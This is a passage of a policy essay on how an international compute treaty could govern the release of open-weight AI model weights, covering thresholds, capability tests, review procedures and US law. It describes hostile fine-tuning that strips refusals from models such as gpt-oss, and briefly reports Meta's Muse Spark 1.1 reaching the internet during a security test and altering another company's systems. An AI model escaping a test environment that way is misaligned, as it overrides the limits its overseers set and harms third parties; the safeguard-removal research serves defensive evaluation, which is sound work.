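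American developers accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale, in violation of their terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee. Critics replied that the American companies had themselves trained on other people's writing without permission. Another explanation for the Chinese developers' progress is that they are competent. The Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* calls this the simplest explanation for the success of Z.ai, which has been building GLM models since 2021. Both explanations could be right, because proof that a company collected answers would not show how much its model learned from them.

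### What the lag means for a treaty

If a treaty stopped closed models at a cap and let open developers train up to the same level, the best closed models would stop improving and open models would catch up, probably within a year on the estimates above. Any government could then download a model as good as the best closed one, so a country that entered the pause ahead would lose its lead even if nobody cheated.

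A cap as low as the MIRI draft's would slow this down. Five of the six developers in the first table are American or Chinese, so a treaty between the United States and China would bind them. They could not lawfully train another model like Kimi K3 or Ergo, but they could still improve their existing models within the limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. It is uncertain how much they could improve them, since Moonshot does not say how much compute K3.1 Pro's post-training used. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, open developers could continue much as they do now.

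If the treaty lets some projects continue above the cap, for instance to study safety, the lag between frontier and open-weight models also helps determine how long only those projects have their abilities. A lead of a few months can be valuable. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before similar models became public, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a few months would be far too short if the parties wanted to keep a dangerous ability exclusive for years.

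An exempted project could probably stay ahead for longer than the measured lag suggests. Developers behind the frontier can now use as much compute as they can afford and buy access to the models they are trying to match, and the treaty could prevent both.

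## Where could a treaty draw the line for permitted release?

Treaty drafters have thought much harder about which models states may train than about which they may publish. A treaty that restricted release would need to base the limit on something measurable, and each plausible measure has a serious weakness.

### Release in the existing drafts

None of Scher and colleagues' fifteen articles includes a rule on releasing weights. The closest is Article VIII, which forbids parties from sharing prohibited research, including by publishing it. Weights are a product of research rather than a description of it, so the article would probably cover a release only if the accompanying files revealed a forbidden method. They could do so, because users need to know a model's architecture to run its weights. But if the developer had used only approved techniques, the files would not reveal a forbidden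 method.

Article XIII lets the treaty body test models from declared training runs. Other parties may access those models only with the owner's permission. This clause seems meant to protect trade secrets, but it also lets the owner grant access to everyone.

The United States and China could improvise a release rule without amending the treaty. Inspectors from both countries must approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and may require changes to it, so either side could refuse approval until the developer promised to keep the weights private. This would extend a power meant for checking training methods, and it would not cover legacy models. Among the steps Scher and colleagues list to take before any treaty is for the United States to work with China on standards for open weights and testing, covering risks such as biological weapons.

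*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an older draft, comes much closer to a release rule. It would oblige states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Publishing weights is a form of transfer, so the draft would forbid it for existing models as well as new ones. The ban on possession would also cover anyone with DeepSeek-V3 on a hard drive, and governments could not find most of the copies.

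Miotti and Wasil would require anyone developing or using a system trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP to show that they were following appropriate safeguards. They don't ban the transfer of such systems, but a developer could hardly publish a model in the ordinary way if everyone who downloaded it had to satisfy a regulator.

Other proposals leave readers to infer a rule on release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which development needs rigorous oversight. That oversight would include audits of information security, according to a forum post about the proposal, *new ai safety treaty paper out*. A developer that had to prove it could protect its weights from theft would presumably be barred from publishing them, but a treaty should state this explicitly. Koopmanschap and Barten list 34 kinds of enforcement measure from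 eight proposals, and none restricts publication. They looked only at agreements that rely on controlling hardware, so their list is weak evidence of drafters' views on open weights.

### Five candidates

Release is irreversible, so a developer must be able to measure its model against the line before publishing. Rival governments must be able to check the measurement, and the line must keep its meaning as methods improve. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses similar criteria to judge the conditions on which parties might relax a compute cap. Finke ranks accuracy (how well a condition tracks the real risk) above ease of verification, and warns that more of one generally means less of the other. The same is true of release:

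| Line | Can a developer measure it before release? | Can a rival check it? | Does it stay valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compute cap | Yes, from training records | Yes for monitored runs, with difficulty for legacy models | No, it loosens as methods improve |
| A lower compute threshold | Yes, from training records | Yes, down to the level where monitoring starts | Only if the parties keep lowering it |
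| Tested dangerous capabilities | Partly, since tests can miss abilities | Yes, if inspectors can run the model | Fairly well, if the tests are kept current |
| Marginal risk | Partly, by comparison with public models | Yes, but the parties may dispute the baseline | No, it loosens with every release |
| A fixed delay after first deployment | Yes | Yes, if the first deployment was public | The date does, but it doesn't track danger |

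### Using the cap itself

The simplest rule would ban releasing the weights of any model trained with more compute than the cap. It would add nothing for ordinary new models, since the treaty would already ban training them above the cap, but it would cover closed models trained before the treaty and models trained under an exemption.

Inspectors would already have the records for exempted models. Legacy models are harder to check because outsiders don't know how much compute went into them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates for the company's Claude models have typically been too high. A treaty could presume that a closed legacy model is above the cap until its owner opens the records and proves otherwise.

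A high cap would make the rule nearly useless. Kaplan says that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. (A US export rule of January 2025 used the same figure for closed weights.) Two of the drafts set the cap at 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times what those models took, so Anthropic could have trained them and published their weights.

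Scher and colleagues chose a low cap on training compute to keep developers well away from superintelligence. But a model far from superintelligence could still be a great help to a hacker. Its developer might reasonably offer it as a monitored service and refuse to publish its weights. Negotiators who took misuse seriously would therefore want a release threshold below the cap.

### A lower threshold, and how fast it would fall

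Suppose that a model trained with D FLOP, using the methods available when the treaty starts, is just dangerous enough that nobody should publish it. If researchers keep improving those methods so that the same ability takes g times less compute each year, then after t years the release threshold has to be

R(t) = D / g^t

Scher and colleagues use an estimate of g = 3. Ho and colleagues (2025) put it at about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The table below applies both estimates to D = 10^24 FLOP, along with a slower rate of 1.2 discussed below.

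| Years after the treaty starts | g = 1.2 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 8.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 6.9 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 4.0 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| Years until the threshold falls below 10^22 | 25 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The last row matters because the MIRI draft requires developers to report only training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Once the release threshold falls below that level, the treaty body has no code, data or inspectors' notes for some of the models it is supposed to restrict. With g = 6, the threshold after three years is low enough that 16 H100s could reach it in less than four days, and the draft lets anyone own that many without declaring them.

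Inspectors could not work out the training compute from the published file, because it shows how many weights there are but not how many tokens the developer trained them on. The parties could also lower the reporting threshold, but they would then have to supervise many small projects.

The post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would become a problem sooner, because the release threshold would fall below it after 2.1 years at the slower of the two published rates and 1.3 years at the faster. From then on, someone who downloaded a permitted model could, with the inspectors' approval, lawfully post-train it with more compute than the original developer had been allowed to use.

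Unlike a falling cap on training compute, a falling release threshold doesn't require inspectors to search for ever smaller hidden clusters, because anyone can see a release on a public website. The difficulty is proving how the developer made the model.

#### How reliable are the growth rates?

Both figures are averages over a period when anyone could publish research, and neither is fixed. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, which suggests that g is not small. Comparing GPT-5 with Kimi K2.5 would imply a much higher rate, but that is a single pair of models, and distillation may account for part of the saving.

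Distillation, which trains a model on a larger model's answers, is a problem for any compute threshold because the developer counts only the training of its own model. Generating the answers doesn't change any weights, so the MIRI draft would treat it as inference and leave it out of the total.

Algorithmic progress has probably already used up the margin that Scher and colleagues left for it in the draft, and no government has yet agreed to negotiate. They chose the thresholds of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP to suit the methods of mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, repeats them unchanged. At the two published rates of progress, by December 2026 a run of 10^24 FLOP should produce a model that would have needed between 4 × 10^24 and 11 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

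D is even less certain than g. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. If D were 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^24, the parties could safely allow release of every model below the MIRI cap, but only for 4.2 years at g = 3 or 2.6 years at g = 6.

#### What research restrictions would change

The MIRI draft's ban on research into more efficient training is meant to reduce g. If the ban worked perfectly, g would be 1 and the release threshold would never need to move. If some progress continued and g were 1.2, the threshold would still be above half its original level after three years and would take 25 years to fall to the reporting line. Writing a fixed threshold into the treaty is reasonable only if g stays this low.

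The ban would have to be broad. Finke points out that better training data also makes models more capable under a fixed cap. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict any improvement in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using frontier models, as well as research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. This would probably keep g lower than the narrower MIRI version would, but do more harm to ordinary science.

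Sudden jumps are the other worry. An advance as large as the transformer, worth a factor of about seven, would use up nearly half of 25 years' allowance at g = 1.2 in one step. Inspectors check that runs above 10^22 FLOP use approved techniques, so they might catch a developer who used such an advance on a large model, but they would not see it in a small one.

Scher and colleagues warn that new prompting methods discovered after a model's release could make it perform much better on some critical test. The parties could then lower the threshold for the next model, but copies of the released one would already be widespread. They would therefore have to set the threshold below R(t) from the start. If they expected later improvements to be worth a fivefold increase in compute, they would divide D by five as well.

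### The European Union's threshold

The EU AI Act (2024) is the main example of a compute threshold in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The developer may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate models below it on other grounds.

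Below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires of others. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk. Crossing the threshold triggers further duties, but the Act does not forbid developers to publish models above it.

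The Act addresses one loophole in the MIRI definition by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data toward a model's total. This makes distillation more visible, although the total still leaves out the computation used to train the model that produced the data.

The Act's compute threshold is outdated. On Epoch AI's compute estimates, even Kimi K2.5 would not trigger the presumption. To cover models in December 2026 that are as capable as those it covered when the Act entered into force in August 2024, the threshold would have to be about 8 × 10^23 FLOP at g = 3 or 1.5 × 10^23 at g = 6. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps, but the Commission must first identify them.

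### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A line based on what a model can do would fit the danger better. The treaty might forbid publishing any model that can substantially help a novice make a pathogen, or that can turn software flaws into working attacks without expert guidance.

The parties could make publication depend on tests of a model's abilities, which the treaty body could run under its existing Article XIII power. A training cap based on ability was ruled out because nobody can predict a model's abilities before it is trained. That objection is much weaker against a release rule, because by the time a developer considers publishing, the model exists and inspectors can test it.

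Confidentiality should also be less of an obstacle than usual, because a company that plans to publish its weights next month loses little by showing them to foreign inspectors this month. If the model fails the inspection, however, the inspectors will already have had access to weights deemed too dangerous to release under the treaty, and the company will regret submitting them.

Unlike compute thresholds, capability tests reward developers for making models safer, for instance by cutting hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot says it did. The American company Thinking Machines, which argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* for publishing safe models, is studying whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. If they can, and the separation survives fine-tuning by people trying to restore the dangerous abilities, a treaty could permit the release of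 quite powerful models.

The main weakness of testing is that failing to find an ability doesn't prove the model lacks it. Testers may use poor prompts or give up too soon, and developers have a strong reason to pass. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy whatever condition a treaty sets, regardless of what the drafters meant by it. A secret or frequently changed test would help, but developers would find it harder to use before they had paid for training.

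A line based on capabilities lasts longer than a compute threshold, because "substantial help with making a pathogen" means much the same thing however little compute someone used to train the model. The treaty body would still need to update its testing methods. It might also relax the line if, for example, better software defences made a certain kind of cyberattack ineffective.

### Comparing a model with what is already public

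A marginal-risk rule would permit a release unless it noticeably added to the danger from existing models and tools. This would avoid bans that do little for security, such as blocking a sixth model that can write a given kind of malware when five others can already be downloaded. Testers can give the new model and the best public one the same tasks, so the difference between them is about as easy to measure as ability itself.

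If a treaty let each new open model exceed the best existing one by a limited margin, the gains would add up, because each permitted release would raise the baseline for the next. Suppose the limit were five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Four releases a year could all obey the rule and still raise the level of public models by 20 points, which is faster than the closed frontier has risen since late 2024.

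The baseline also depends on the least cautious developer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Under a marginal-risk rule, that release would relax the limit for everyone else. A release by a firm outside the treaty, or a party's leak of an illegal model, would have the same effect. The parties could prevent this by fixing the baseline on the day the treaty took effect, but the rule would then be an ordinary capability threshold, set at whatever level released models had reached by that day.

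### Waiting for a fixed period

A treaty could instead let developers publish any model a fixed time after they first deployed it. Inspectors would need to check little more than the deployment date. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks after deploying it, but under a twelve-month rule it would have had to wait until October 2027.

During the delay, defenders could use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses, and regulators could see how people misuse it. Thinking Machines favours staged releases and support for defenders for similar reasons. The delay would change little unless it were longer than the existing lag, so a six-month wait after a frontier model's first deployment might have little effect on the developers furthest behind.

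The parties would have to define first deployment carefully. A company could start the delay by selling access to three friendly customers, or could use a model internally for a year and have no public deployment date. Finke finds that fixed time limits are easy to verify and have good precedents, but may expire while the danger remains. Finke is discussing limits on a cap, which the parties can vote to extend, whereas they could not extend a delay on release once the weights were out.

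A delay works least well under a treaty whose cap stops progress at the frontier, which is also the kind of treaty that most needs a release rule. The best closed model would still be the best model when its waiting period ended. The same government that hid 1,000 chips could download it then and save the same years of training.

### Tiers of access

Developers have more options than publishing a model or keeping it private, although these rules all assume only those two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range from models that only their developers can use, to paid access over the internet, to downloadable weights, to releases that include the data and code.

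In a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues propose matching the degree of access to the evidence of safety. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it under rules like those that protect medical data in the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. They also raise the possibility that some future models will be too dangerous for any form of open access.

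Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to develop safety thresholds and tests together, but don't say what the thresholds should be. They suggest borrowing from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers regularly assess new technology. They concede that the institutes have different priorities. They also have little confidence in licences, because Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open models despite terms that prohibited it.

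The scheme was designed mainly to reduce misuse, and its tier for approved downloads suits a compute treaty badly. Even if a university researcher passes every check, their government may want the weights. If that government is violating the treaty, an approved download to a laboratory in its country is as useful to it as a public release, and harder for other parties to notice. A treaty would therefore have to count any transfer of weights outside monitored facilities as a release. Sandboxes and paid access would be acceptable, because the weights stay where they are.

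A treaty could use both compute thresholds and capability tests to decide which models may be released. Developers could release models trained below a low compute threshold without review, so the treaty body wouldn't have to test every student project. Models between that threshold and the cap would have to pass capability tests before their developers could publish the weights. Models above the cap would stay inside monitored data centres and be available only as a service. The parties would have to revise the lowest threshold most often, but an error in it would be less serious than if compute alone decided every release.

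## How would an international body review a model before release?

No international body has decided whether a developer may publish an AI model. The MIRI draft would give its treaty body most of the access that a reviewer needs, because inspectors would already supervise the training of any model above 10^22 FLOP. It would not let the treaty body refuse a release, so the parties would have to add that power, along with a procedure that two governments that distrust each other could accept.

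### The steps of a review

The table sets out a plausible procedure for reviewing a new model trained below the cap, assuming the parties have made publication depend on capability tests.

| Stage | What the MIRI draft already provides | What a release rule would add |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Code, data and a compute estimate before any run above 10^22 FLOP | Notice of the planned release and of every version the developer will publish |
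| Custody | Copies of the model on request, including the final one | A check that the published file matches the tested one |
| Capability tests | Evaluations by the treaty body's officials under Article XIII | A rule that a failed test blocks publication |
| Tests after hostile fine-tuning | "Other tests" under Article XIII | An explicit mandate and a computing budget |
| Decision | Approval of training runs, and orders to pause them | Approval of publication, with a deadline |
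| Appeal | Disputes between states under Article XI | A route for developers |
| Conditions | Changes to a planned training run | Staged access |

The treaty body would have none of these records for a closed legacy model. Article XIII lets it test only models from declared training or post-training, so the parties would have to extend the article to legacy models. Pause orders wouldn't help either, since a finished model has no training run to pause.

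Inspectors must also make sure the developer publishes the file they tested. When they take custody of the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), they can compute its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes. After the release, anyone can compute the public file's hash and compare it with the inspectors' hash.

Hostile fine-tuning, in which the treaty body fine-tunes a model to see how dangerous it could become, would count as a training run under the draft's definitions. Above 10^22 FLOP, the body would need written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10^23 FLOP, it would need an exemption for safety evaluations, which either country could veto. A standing exemption for release reviews would solve this problem.

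The draft sets no deadline for approving a training run. A release review would need one, since a government could otherwise hold back a rival's model indefinitely without explaining why. If the deadline passed without a decision, the ban on publishing the model would have to stay in place, because nobody can reverse a release. The treaty could discourage stalling by sending every overdue case straight to appeal.

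Article XI is a poor way to appeal a blocked release. It lets one state raise a concern about another, and the second state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and respond within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can adjudicate. A company would have to persuade its government to bring the case, and if the United States or China had blocked the release, that country would also be one of the judges. An independent technical panel would be fairer, at least on questions such as whether the inspectors ran a test properly.

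Reviewers could also set conditions for a release instead of refusing it. They might let a developer offer the model as a service for six months, then repeat the tests, taking into account any abilities its users had discovered.

### Why reviewers would have to attack the model

Anyone who downloads a model can change it, so reviewers have to estimate the abilities of the most dangerous version someone could make from it. That version can score much higher on tests of dangerous abilities than the original. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about zero on a set of questions covering the stages of making a biological weapon, because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI's researchers trained it further, it scored above 20 per cent, the approximate score for human experts.

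*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment, which OpenAI ran before it published the weights. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker, making one version of the model as capable as they could in biology and another in hacking.

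They compared both versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other three tests. It was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four further tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek-R1.

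Extra training in hacking barely helped. The gain on professional-level competition problems was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues think the main obstacles were general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which training on hacking problems didn't fix.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The evidence supports that conclusion reasonably well for the kind of attacker OpenAI imagined. But Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have drawn more capability from the model.

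An outside check on this work shows how much a reviewer can depend on the developer's cooperation. METR (2025) examined the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. Six of the 17 were for additional tests, and OpenAI adopted two of those. OpenAI would consider only changes that it could make within 14 business days. It told METR that it had set thresholds for High biological risk in advance, but didn't say what they were. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed a reference to an unpublished draft from its review.

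A treaty body's reviewers would need to set the pass mark themselves and announce it before they saw the model, even if they kept the questions secret. They would also have to consider stronger attackers. METR points out that OpenAI's study excluded anyone with more resources than its imagined attacker, and a government violating a compute treaty would probably have far more resources.

### Do any safeguards survive fine-tuning?

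A developer might hope to pass the review by building a model that is hard to make dangerous. Training a model to refuse doesn't achieve this. Researchers have done better by preventing a model from learning dangerous facts.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the ordinary ones on general tests, but much worse on harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. They resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. However, the filtered models could use dangerous information that a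 user supplied, and no defence held against a combination of attacks.

Filtering proved less durable in a study of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning then restored almost all of the lost ability. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost at most about $80.

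Small biological models would escape a review that relied on compute thresholds. At six FLOP per weight per token, the largest model in the study took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP to train, so under the MIRI draft its developer wouldn't even have to report it. Maiwald and colleagues warn that misuse of biological models could help people design new pathogens. To cover that danger, the parties would have to include some models in the review because of their subject, regardless of size.

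In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi reported a way to strengthen filtering. While training models on filtered text, they periodically trained the models to become worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make a model of about a billion weights predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million tokens for filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. The method could become valuable if that trend continues in much larger models, but 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as twenty novels.

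The table compares the approximate computation in each attack, using the same rule for the text models:

| Safeguard | Model | Result of hostile fine-tuning | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Still resistant after 305 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| Filtering, Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion weights, proteins | Lost ability restored | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^19 |
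| Filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights | Matched the unfiltered model after 0.10 million tokens | 6 × 10^14 |
| Filtering with suppression, Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights | Matched the unfiltered model after 2.09 million tokens | 1.3 × 10^16 |

The large gap between the two results for filtering text probably comes mostly from how the researchers measured success. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical text. *TamperBench* (2026) argues that studies in this field use such different attacks and measures that nobody can compare them. It offers a common set of nine attacks and reports results for 21 open-weight models. A treaty body would need something similar, so that developers in every country faced the same test.

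### Would a safeguard hold against a state?

All the amounts of compute in the table are trivial for a government. The MIRI draft allows 10^23 FLOP of post-training, more than 4,000 times the largest of them. Fine-tuning even a model as big as Amazon's Ergo on 305 million tokens would take only about 10^20 FLOP, which the hidden cluster of 1,000 chips described earlier could perform in under two minutes.

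O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data may be harder to obtain than computing power. They used material from a project that cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100, but only if they already had suitable data. The need for data could stop an amateur, but a government with its own weapons laboratories may already have it, and most other governments could pay scientists to produce it.

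A more basic limit is that filtering removes specific knowledge, while a state cheating on a compute treaty mainly wants a model that is good at reasoning, programming and AI research. A developer could hardly remove those abilities without ruining the product. Even specific knowledge can survive partial filtering. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining and saw no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

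No published safeguard would hold against a state for long, so reviewers should count safeguards only when they consider what novices and small groups could do with a model.

Reviewers should also spend more than the attacker OpenAI imagined would. At the prices and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume, a million dollars buys about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which the hidden cluster could perform in three and a half days. A test with 10^24 FLOP would cost the treaty body about $3.3 million. The body could afford that for the few most capable models submitted each year, but not for every model.

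### Vetoes and secrets

The effect of the American and Chinese vetoes would depend on whether developers needed the treaty body's approval to publish a model. If they did, either country could block any release. If they could publish unless the body objected, China could veto the objection and let a Chinese company publish a dangerous model.

Requiring approval from both the American and Chinese governments is safer, but it would let each block releases to hurt the other's companies. Four of the six leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American official could damage them by repeatedly finding fault with their models, and China could retaliate against Amazon. Either country could also block a French company such as Mistral, whose government would have no veto. The parties could reduce this abuse by allowing a veto only if the objecting country had a test result that the treaty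 body could reproduce. Washington and Beijing might accept that limit for models well below the compute cap, but probably not for those near it.

The draft is also inconsistent about confidentiality. Article XIII bars sharing a model with other parties without its owner's consent, but Article X requires the treaty body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. If weights count as information, a company that submitted a model for review would be handing it to both governments. Scher and colleagues would need to exclude weights from Article X explicitly.

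An open-weight developer might worry more about its training data and code, which would help a competitor build the next model.

If hostile fine-tuning succeeds during the review, it produces a model optimised for making pathogens or breaking into computers, within reach of inspectors from rival states. OpenAI never released the versions of gpt-oss it fine-tuned this way. A treaty body could restrict these tests to monitored facilities and delete the resulting weights in front of inspectors from both countries. The draft already forbids inspectors to remove storage devices from training sites, and the same rule would make sense at the test facilities.

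The test questions are sensitive too. American and Chinese officials are unlikely to show each other their best questions about biological weapons. Each country could bring a sealed test and reveal only the score, but the other would then have to trust that a failing score was real. A shared set of less sensitive questions would avoid this problem but make the test less accurate.

### Abilities that appear after approval

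Reviewers can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. An early version of ProtocolQA, one of OpenAI's biology tests, overestimated models' abilities, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. An error like that delays a harmless release. If the reviewers miss a dangerous ability, the treaty body can't withdraw the model after release.

Reviewers may also judge a model correctly, only for later techniques to make it more dangerous. Z.ai, for instance, credited post-training alone for GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2. A reviewer who approved the release of GLM-5.2 would have approved much of what someone needed to build its more dangerous successor. Hostile fine-tuning is meant to reveal this potential, but reviewers working to a deadline with today's methods might not match what a developer achieves a few months later. They would need a safety margin, and would have to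 refuse some models that looked safe when reviewed.

The international body could not review the many thousands of modified versions that people make of popular models. The treaty could require a new review only for versions made with more than a set amount of post-training compute, perhaps the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires approval. The review of the original model would have to account for all modifications below that threshold, which is another reason for reviewers to attack a model hard before approving it.

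The treaty body should also keep retesting models that are already public. If a new technique made one of them much more dangerous, the body could at least refuse to approve the release of similar models until it understood why.

### How existing reviews work

British and American government testers already examine open-weight models together. They examined Kimi K3 but had no power to stop its release, and other models they have assessed, such as GLM-5.2, were already available for anyone to download. Their work shows that two governments can agree on tests and publish a joint result. The United States and China would find this harder, because Britain and the United States are close allies.

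The US government also started a voluntary safety review for AI models in 2026 and has disclosed little about it. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), the review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. The campaign argued for the value of open models in general after some officials suggested restricting Chinese ones. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but thinks the exemption goes too far.

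Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If MacCarthy is right about the scheme, the exemption would have a strange result: Muse Spark 1.2 would not be reviewed, because Meta would be giving up control of it.

Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did. This answers an argument often made for leaving open models out of review, that testing their safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. That is true, but it is a weaker reply because the developer of a closed model can still shut down the account.

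Outside such schemes, developers mostly review themselves. The Centre for Future Generations found in July 2025 that the industry had no common standard for deciding when to publish weights. It noted that Meta had recently published its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

Biology has an older example of review before publication. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted their papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to examine them, and in December the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals delayed the papers while the debate continued.

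In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March, the American board examined revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

The board could only advise, and the review worked as well as it did because the scientists and journals chose to wait. Even so, qualified experts changed their minds within about three months and still disagreed about one paper. If an AI review board approved a model and reversed its decision three months later, it would be too late to stop the release.

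The compromise of publishing the influenza research without the details failed partly because nobody had a workable system for sharing those details with the scientists and health officials who needed them. A treaty body that wanted to offer restricted access instead of a full release would have to build such a system before its first difficult case. It would have an advantage over the influenza reviewers, because researchers can use a model through a monitored service without holding the weights.

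## Could governments lawfully stop the publication of weights?

The American biosecurity board could only give scientists advice, and a treaty body would have little more power over a company, because a treaty binds the states that join it. If the treaty body refused a release, Amazon would have to comply only if American law required it, and Moonshot only if Chinese law did, so each government would have to pass suitable laws. China could probably do this quickly. The United States would need a law that survived a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

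The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that applied it to private companies. If a compute treaty left a similar gap, a company that published a model during it would break no law. The treaty also could not override the Constitution. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), which concerned military trials of soldiers' wives abroad, a plurality of the Supreme Court held that an international agreement cannot free the government from constitutional limits.

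### American export rules

The closest thing the United States has to a law on releasing weights is its export controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). These rules restrict sending certain technology abroad and, in some cases, sharing it with foreigners inside the country. But they exempt unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain and pass on freely. Posting a file on a public website qualifies, according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the exemption.

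A company may need a licence to send a file to a foreign laboratory but not to publish the same file. This exclusion for published files has two exceptions, one for some encryption software and one for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The gun exception is a useful precedent for controlling weights, because machines also use weights directly, without anyone reading them.

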